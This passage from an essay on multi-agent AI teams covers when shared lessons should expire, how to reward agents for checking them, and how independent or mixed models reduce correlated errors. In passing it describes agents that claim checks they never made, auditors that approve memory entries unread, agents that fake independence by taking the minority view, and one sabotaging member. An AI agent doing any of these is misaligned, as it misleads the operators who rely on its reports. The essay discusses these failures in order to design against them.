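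A lesson should expire sooner when more agents share it. If a hundred agents share the result, b in the formula becomes 1,000 and T falls below one, so somebody should test the lesson every week.

The formula assumes that the rate of change is known and steady. An operator might have to estimate the rate from how often past lessons failed a new test, and a major software release could make many lessons wrong at once. The expiry date must also run from the original test, which requires a record of each lesson's provenance. If the date ran from the latest copy, copying alone would postpone it indefinitely.

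Existing systems mostly retire lessons in response to events or poor results. *SKILL.nb* (2026) found that skills that had once worked failed more often when the system could no longer demote or retire them, though this result comes from a single run. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (*TRACE*, 2026) studied an agent that leaves a team of five and returns after the others have changed the plans. Their system checks each of the agent's memories against what happened while it was away. They warn against discarding memories by age alone, because an old constraint may still apply.

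Their system helped most when a change undermined a memory without mentioning it, as when a new destination makes a train recommendation useless. In such cases it was 18.5 to 27.5 points more accurate than the best of the other methods they ran on all three models, but used about 2.3 times as much computing. It gave no consistent gain when new information explicitly replaced the old. In a smaller comparison, a method that updated memories as soon as a change arrived was more accurate still, at 81% against 59%, but used four times as much computing as their system. All these methods need some sign that a change has occurred. The calendar provider gives no notice, so only a date or a new test would help there.

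A date on a lesson also helps only if it prompts an agent to check the lesson. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six inherited memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory warned against repeating a discount that had lost customers, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up that warning's source in about a fifth of cases, and 77% of their decisions still followed the withdrawn warning.

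When Nakayashiki used one of the two look-ups to check the outdated memory, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current record, up from 34. A real system would not know in advance which memory was outdated. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did not clearly change what agents looked up. But in a related test, telling agents to prefer memories that limit an action they were considering raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. When checks are scarce, an operator may gain more from directing them well than from adding dates.

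### Securing a supply of checkers

An expired lesson is useful only if somebody tests it again. The simplest way to ensure this is to reserve a fixed share of agents for testing, even when copiers seem to be doing better. In Rogers' model, the best share of copiers is well below the equilibrium share, so reserving testers could raise the average payoff.

Experiments with language models give only indirect and mixed support for keeping a reserve of testers. Srinivasan and colleagues found that putting one coder in charge of safety led teams to test more, but Jha and colleagues found that forcing some independent search did not reliably help groups. A reserve can also fail if all the testers have the same blind spot.

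The alternative is to reward agents for checking, which works like a larger finder's share. A calendar agent that replaces a week-old result ends up 3 points worse off, so a reward of slightly more than 3 points would make the test worthwhile. If a hundred agents split that, each would give up about 0.03 points, far less than it gains from the fresher result.

But a payment for every reported check also rewards agents that report checks they never made. Similarly, Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EQUIMEM*, show that auditors voting on new entries will approve them unread if careful reading takes effort and an auditor's vote doesn't affect its own payoff. Even an auditor that cares about the outcome has less reason to read carefully in a large group. If ten others each approve with probability one half, one more vote decides the outcome 25% of the time. With a hundred others, this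 falls to 8%.

Their system, EquiMem, avoids the problem by not asking for votes. While agents debate a question, they search the shared memory anyway. EquiMem takes some of those searches and calculates how much a proposed entry would change the results. In one version, it also checks whether the entry would turn up in an unusually wide range of searches. The two scores, each between 0 and 1, combine as

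ρ = √(detection score × alignment score)

and the system admits the entry if ρ is at least the median of recently admitted ones. In one example, an agent proposed an entry naming the wrong director of *E.T.* This would have displaced a correct entry in another agent's search results, so ρ was only 0.24, below the threshold of 0.52.

Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with six copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, in three debate systems with four kinds of memory. The four tasks were answering questions that require several facts, answering questions about long conversations, simulated housework and online shopping. EquiMem had the highest average score in all 48 combinations of system, memory and task. In one combination, accuracy on the multi-fact questions was 34% without screening, 41% when a language model audited each entry, and 56% with EquiMem, though scores varied by about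 8 points between runs. EquiMem added 0.9 seconds per question, compared with 16.5 for the audit.

However, EquiMem compares an entry only with the existing memory, not with the world, so it does not verify the entry independently. Early in a debate, when the memory is almost empty, it gives false entries the maximum score. It also fails when agents share a misconception. In one case, most of the agents associated a new job with New York, so their searches supported a false entry about where somebody worked, and the system accepted it. EquiMem might also protect outdated lessons. In a memory full of entries for procedure A, a correct report that procedure B now works would disturb the search results much as a false report would.

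Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, changed the rewards instead. Their agents work on an answer in turn, each seeing what came before. Agent i receives

Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P·[C < B] + γ(cᵢ/B)C

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of the agent's effort, n the number of agents, C the quality of the final answer and cᵢ the quality of the agent's own contribution. The agent receives a penalty P if C is below a threshold B. ρ sets how much the group shares, and γ sets a bonus that grows with both the agent's contribution and the final result.

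They prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has a single equilibrium in which every agent contributes and the group reaches the threshold. Part of this follows from two assumptions. The first is that every agent contributes at least something, since a language model always produces some text. The second is that an agent's share of any improvement in the final answer is worth more than the contribution that produced it. In an ordinary public goods game an agent gets back less than it contributes, so the second assumption removes much of the temptation to free ride before the bonus applies.

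The experiments tested three small models on programming, general knowledge, school mathematics and summarising. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when each copy received only the previous copy's answer.

| | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, given worked examples | 67% | 92% |
| Three copies in turn, without the scheme | 71% | 77% |
| Three copies in turn, with the scheme | 78% | 94% |

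The scheme improved accuracy on both sets of questions, but most of the gain in mathematics only made up for what the group had lost compared with a single copy. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether agents had been free riding without the scheme.

Liang and colleagues rewarded good answers, not checks of stored lessons. To reward checks the same way, an operator would need to score them, which requires knowing which lessons are bad. The operator could plant some lessons it knows are wrong and reward checkers for finding them. If every checker missed a planted lesson, that would also reveal a shared blind spot, but only for the kinds of error the operator had thought to plant.

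## Keeping judgements independent: separate first answers, limited contact and mixed models

Several checks are little better than one if the checkers make the same mistakes. To make their errors more independent, an operator can have agents answer before they see each other's answers, limit which agents exchange results, or run different models. The table shows how each measure affects three sources of shared error.

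| | One agent's mistake, which others copy | An outdated manual that all agents read | A misreading typical of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate first answers | Prevents copying | No effect | No effect |
| Limited contact | Slows the spread | No effect | No effect |
| Mixed models | Little effect if all the models trust the copied answer | Little effect | Helps if the other models read correctly |

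### Separate first answers

In the cascade example, where each agent's test was right 70% of the time, the group settled on the wrong procedure about 25% of the time. If every agent must commit to an answer before seeing any others, no cascade can form, and a vote of eleven such answers is wrong only 8% of the time.

The 8% figure depends on the agents' errors being independent. Suppose instead that all eleven also read the same manual, which misleads them all in one case out of ten. In the other cases each agent is right 78% of the time, independently of the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. The vote is now wrong about 12% of the time, and neither adding agents nor separating them more strictly can bring this below 10%.

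In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 participants estimate the answers to factual questions five times. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw all of the estimates, and a control group saw neither. Seeing the estimates made people's answers more alike without reducing the group's collective error. People also became more confident, although they had little reason to be.

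For example, suppose five agents estimate how many of last month's meetings had nobody invited. The true number is 100, and they answer 40, 60, 70, 90 and 120. If each then moves halfway to the average of 76, the new answers are 58, 68, 73, 83 and 98. The group's average is still 76, so it is as wrong as before. But the answers are now half as far apart, and the true number lies outside their range. This would mislead an outsider who used the range to judge the uncertainty.

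The typical agent still gains by revising its answer, since average individual error falls from 32 to 24. Agents therefore have a reason to look at each other's answers even when the group learns nothing from it. If the first answers share a bias, revising them also makes the agents agree more closely on a wrong value, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out.

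An operator can record agents' first answers before letting them talk, and discussion sometimes helps. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four different models five sets of 100 questions. A vote after four rounds of discussion was right 2 to 14 percentage points more often than a vote of separate answers. But in the experiment by Hao and colleagues with five copies of GPT-4o, reading each other's reasoning left the majority vote unchanged. Perhaps discussion helps different models more because they have more new information to share than copies do.

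### Limited contact

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated agents working on a problem with many fairly good solutions that no small change can improve. Each agent copied its most successful contact if that contact was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change to its own solution. Well-connected groups improved quickly but tended to settle on the first fairly good solution they found, while poorly connected groups took longer and ended up with better ones.

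Zollman (2007) found a similar trade-off in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. His simulated scientists chose between methods of uncertain quality and learned from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone saw everyone else's results, an early run of bad luck could make the whole group abandon the better method, and nobody then produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

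In a simple example, an established procedure succeeds 50% of the time and a new one succeeds 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Ten agents work in five pairs. Each pair tries the new procedure ten times, and agents drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials they know about.

If the pairs share all fifty results, there is a 6% chance that the whole group drops the better procedure. If each pair sees only its own ten results, it has a 17% chance of dropping the better procedure. But the chance that all five pairs drop it is about one in 8,000, so at least one pair almost always keeps using it, and the others can learn from that pair later.

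In the meantime, however, more agents use the worse procedure, 17% on average instead of 6%. The pairs also have to exchange results eventually, or those that were unlucky will never find out.

Preserving alternative solutions matters most when a better solution combines several of them. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (Wu, Dale and Hawkins, 2024) describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016) in which groups looked for the best mixture of ingredients for a virtual remedy. Partially connected groups kept a wider variety of solutions than fully connected ones and were better at finding effective new combinations. According to simulations that Wu and colleagues cite, agents can also avoid settling too early by copying only parts of each other's solutions.

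Later work suggests that limited contact helps only under certain conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that Zollman's result holds mainly when the evidence is weak enough to mislead a whole group. In the example above, if the new procedure succeeded 80% of the time, a group that shared all fifty results would have less than a one in a million chance of dropping it. Separating the pairs would then only slow them down. More contact also raised the payoff in Ilami and Heydari's discovery game with language models.

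In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of concentrating influence in a few people depends on the group's initial estimates, which can vary by question, so one can't judge a network by its structure alone. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people answer 80, 90, 100, 110 and 1,000. The average is 276, so a group that followed one member at random would usually do better than one that gave everyone equal influence. If the answers were spread evenly around 100, equal influence would be better.

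Limited contact also seems a poor choice where the world changes quickly. The calendar provider switches procedures every ten weeks on average, so a result that takes several weeks to reach everyone is often out of date when it arrives.

### Rewarding agents that others listen to

An operator can limit contact between agents, but agents might also keep some independence because it benefits them. De Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2021) modelled how this could happen in *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*. Their simulated agents forecast which of two outcomes will occur. *Informed* agents gather their own evidence and are right 52% of the time in the main simulations. *Followers* adopt the majority opinion among their contacts.

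While most agents are informed, followers are more accurate than informed agents, because a majority of eleven informed agents is right about 55% of the time, more often than a single informed agent. As following spreads, followers mostly copy each other, until following is no more accurate than gathering evidence. This resembles Rogers' paradox, but it can happen even if gathering evidence takes no effort, because following starts out more accurate.

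Letting followers choose contacts by track record made the forecasts worse. Followers mostly agree with each other, so their records improve and worsen together, while an informed agent is sometimes wrong alone. Followers dropped the contact with the worst recent record, which was often an informed agent, even though informed agents were more accurate on average.

de Courson and colleagues then let followers value contacts whose forecasts differ from the rest. After each forecast, a follower updates a contact's score S to

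(1 − γ)S + R + α|R − R̄|

R is 1 if the contact was right and 0 if it was wrong, and R̄ is the average of R over all the follower's contacts. γ sets how quickly old results fade, and α sets how much the follower values originality. An agent's fitness rises with its accuracy and with the number of agents that listen to it, and falls if it gathers evidence.

When the reward for having listeners was moderate, the population stayed diverse. Informed agents were less accurate than followers but made up for it with larger audiences, and followers with a taste for originality became more accurate by listening to them. If the reward was too small, nobody gathered evidence. If it was too large, followers with a taste for originality died out because they had fewer listeners, and the informed agents then lost their audience and died out too.

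Agents can exploit this arrangement by adopting the minority opinion, which makes them look independent without gathering any evidence. This strategy spread when informed agents were right only 52% of the time, and followers lost their advantage. When informed agents were more accurate, agents faking independence were wrong too often to keep their followers. Even in the good equilibrium, followers sometimes settle on a wrong forecast together.

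An operator of AI agents might reward one when others use its test results, as long as somebody later finds out which results were right. The model also assumes that informed agents make errors independently, but agents running the same AI model may not.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Decades ago, software engineers tried to make errors independent with *N-version programming*. Several people each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority.

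Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million random inputs.

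Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together, and programs from different universities shared faults.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame. They suggested, among other explanations, that different people make the same mistakes on the harder parts of a problem.

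Knight and Leveson concluded that relying on chance to supply diversity may not work. Hardware designers look for failures that several designs share and then change the designs to avoid them, and they suggested that software might need something similar. A company buying AI models could apply this by finding out which mistakes its current model makes and choosing a second model that avoids them.

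In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs written with different tools often failed on the same inputs. In 158 pairs of such programs, both failed on some inputs, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same ones. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

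A majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain probably came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 failed about 173 times on average. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their members made the same mistakes.

### How much accuracy to give up for a mixed team

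Begin and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At these correlations, five copies are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judgements, and five different models to about 1.9. A mixed team may have to include weaker models, so whether mixing helps depends on whether the added independence outweighs the lost accuracy.

The answer depends on how the errors arise. Suppose that on a share r of questions all five agents give the same answer, and on the rest they answer independently. The correlation between their errors is then r. If each agent is right with probability p, a majority vote on questions with two options is right with probability

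rp + (1 − r)(10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵)

where the last bracket is the accuracy of five independent agents.

| Accuracy of each agent | Vote of five copies (r = 0.68) | Vote of five different models (r = 0.40) | Accuracy at which the mixed team only matches the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.6% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| 70% | 74.4% | 78.2% | 66.9% |
| 80% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 75.7% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

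Under these assumptions, a company could give up about 2 to 4 percentage points of average accuracy before the mixed team lost its advantage. Other patterns of shared error would give different figures, but variety seems unlikely to make up for much weaker models.

An experiment by Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, suggests the same, although they had a model combine the answers instead of taking a vote. They collected 30 answers from one small model and then added answers from another. Adding a model of about equal accuracy raised the result by around 2%, while adding one that was 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%.

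In the main test, six answers from the best model won 65.7% of comparisons with a reference model, while answers from six different models won 59.1%. The test was hard for the mixed group because the best model won 53% on its own and the other five won between 25% and 44%. But in another test with two equally accurate models, six answers from one of them slightly outperformed three from each.

### Results from mixed teams

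Mixing models reduces correlation. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the correlation on hard general-knowledge questions was 0.89 for teams from one model family and 0.74 for teams drawn from three. On hard science questions, the figures were 0.86 and 0.78. Even with unlimited members, though, the mixed teams would be equivalent to fewer than two independent agents on either set of questions.

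Mixed teams can therefore need fewer agents. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two different agents could match or exceed sixteen identical ones, with an eighth of the calls if each agent answers once. They used small models, and one of their main comparisons was between the mixture and the average of its three models, which is easier to beat than the best of the three.

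A company can also choose models that make different errors. In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose teams of three from eleven small models, using about a thousand questions with known answers from each of seven test sets. Teams chosen for accuracy alone were right 74.7% of the time on new questions. Selecting for different errors as well raised this to 75.5%, while three answers from the best single model gave 71.9%. The extra criterion changed the team on only three of the seven sets, partly because accuracy still had the most weight in the selection. The most accurate models again tended to be the most alike.

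Some mixed teams do worse than their best member. In the experiment by Pappu and colleagues, teams that discussed the questions scored below their best single model on all five question sets. Four of the gaps were 2 points or less, which could be chance with 100 questions, but in mathematics the team scored 63% and the best model 73.5%. Teams often missed correct answers that one of their members had. For 47.5% of the questions in the hardest set, at least one member was right, but the team got only 28% right.

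One reason seems to be that agents compromise. In another test, teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent had the experts' reasoning. The teams' errors were about 80% larger than that agent's, whether or not the others knew who the expert was. Larger teams did worse. Compromising helped when one member tried to sabotage the ranking, because the others' views also diluted that member's influence. The agents ran on small, older models, so newer ones might defer to an expert more readily.

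A team also has to perform well enough to justify its running costs. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams tend to help when agents can work on separate parts of a task, but can do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the last. In Teng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o alone was right 79.1% of the time, more often than their best team of three small models. Paying for a better model may therefore raise accuracy more than adding different models to a team.

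### Using disagreement to decide when to test

A company can check whether different models disagree instead of having them vote. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus flap control system that compares the outputs of two programs and disconnects if they differ too much, leaving the crew to rely on backup procedures. Calendar agents could do something similar by making a trial booking only when two models disagree about which procedure works.

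Suppose each model is right 70% of the time and a trial booking always identifies the right procedure. Two copies with an error correlation of 0.68 would disagree in 13% of cases, and testing those cases would reduce errors from 30% to 23%. Two different models with a correlation of 0.40 would disagree in 25% of cases, and testing those would reduce errors to 17%. The mixed pair needs more tests because its disagreements expose more of its mistakes. In the remaining 17% of cases, both models agree on the wrong procedure, so finding those errors would require testing some cases where the models agree.
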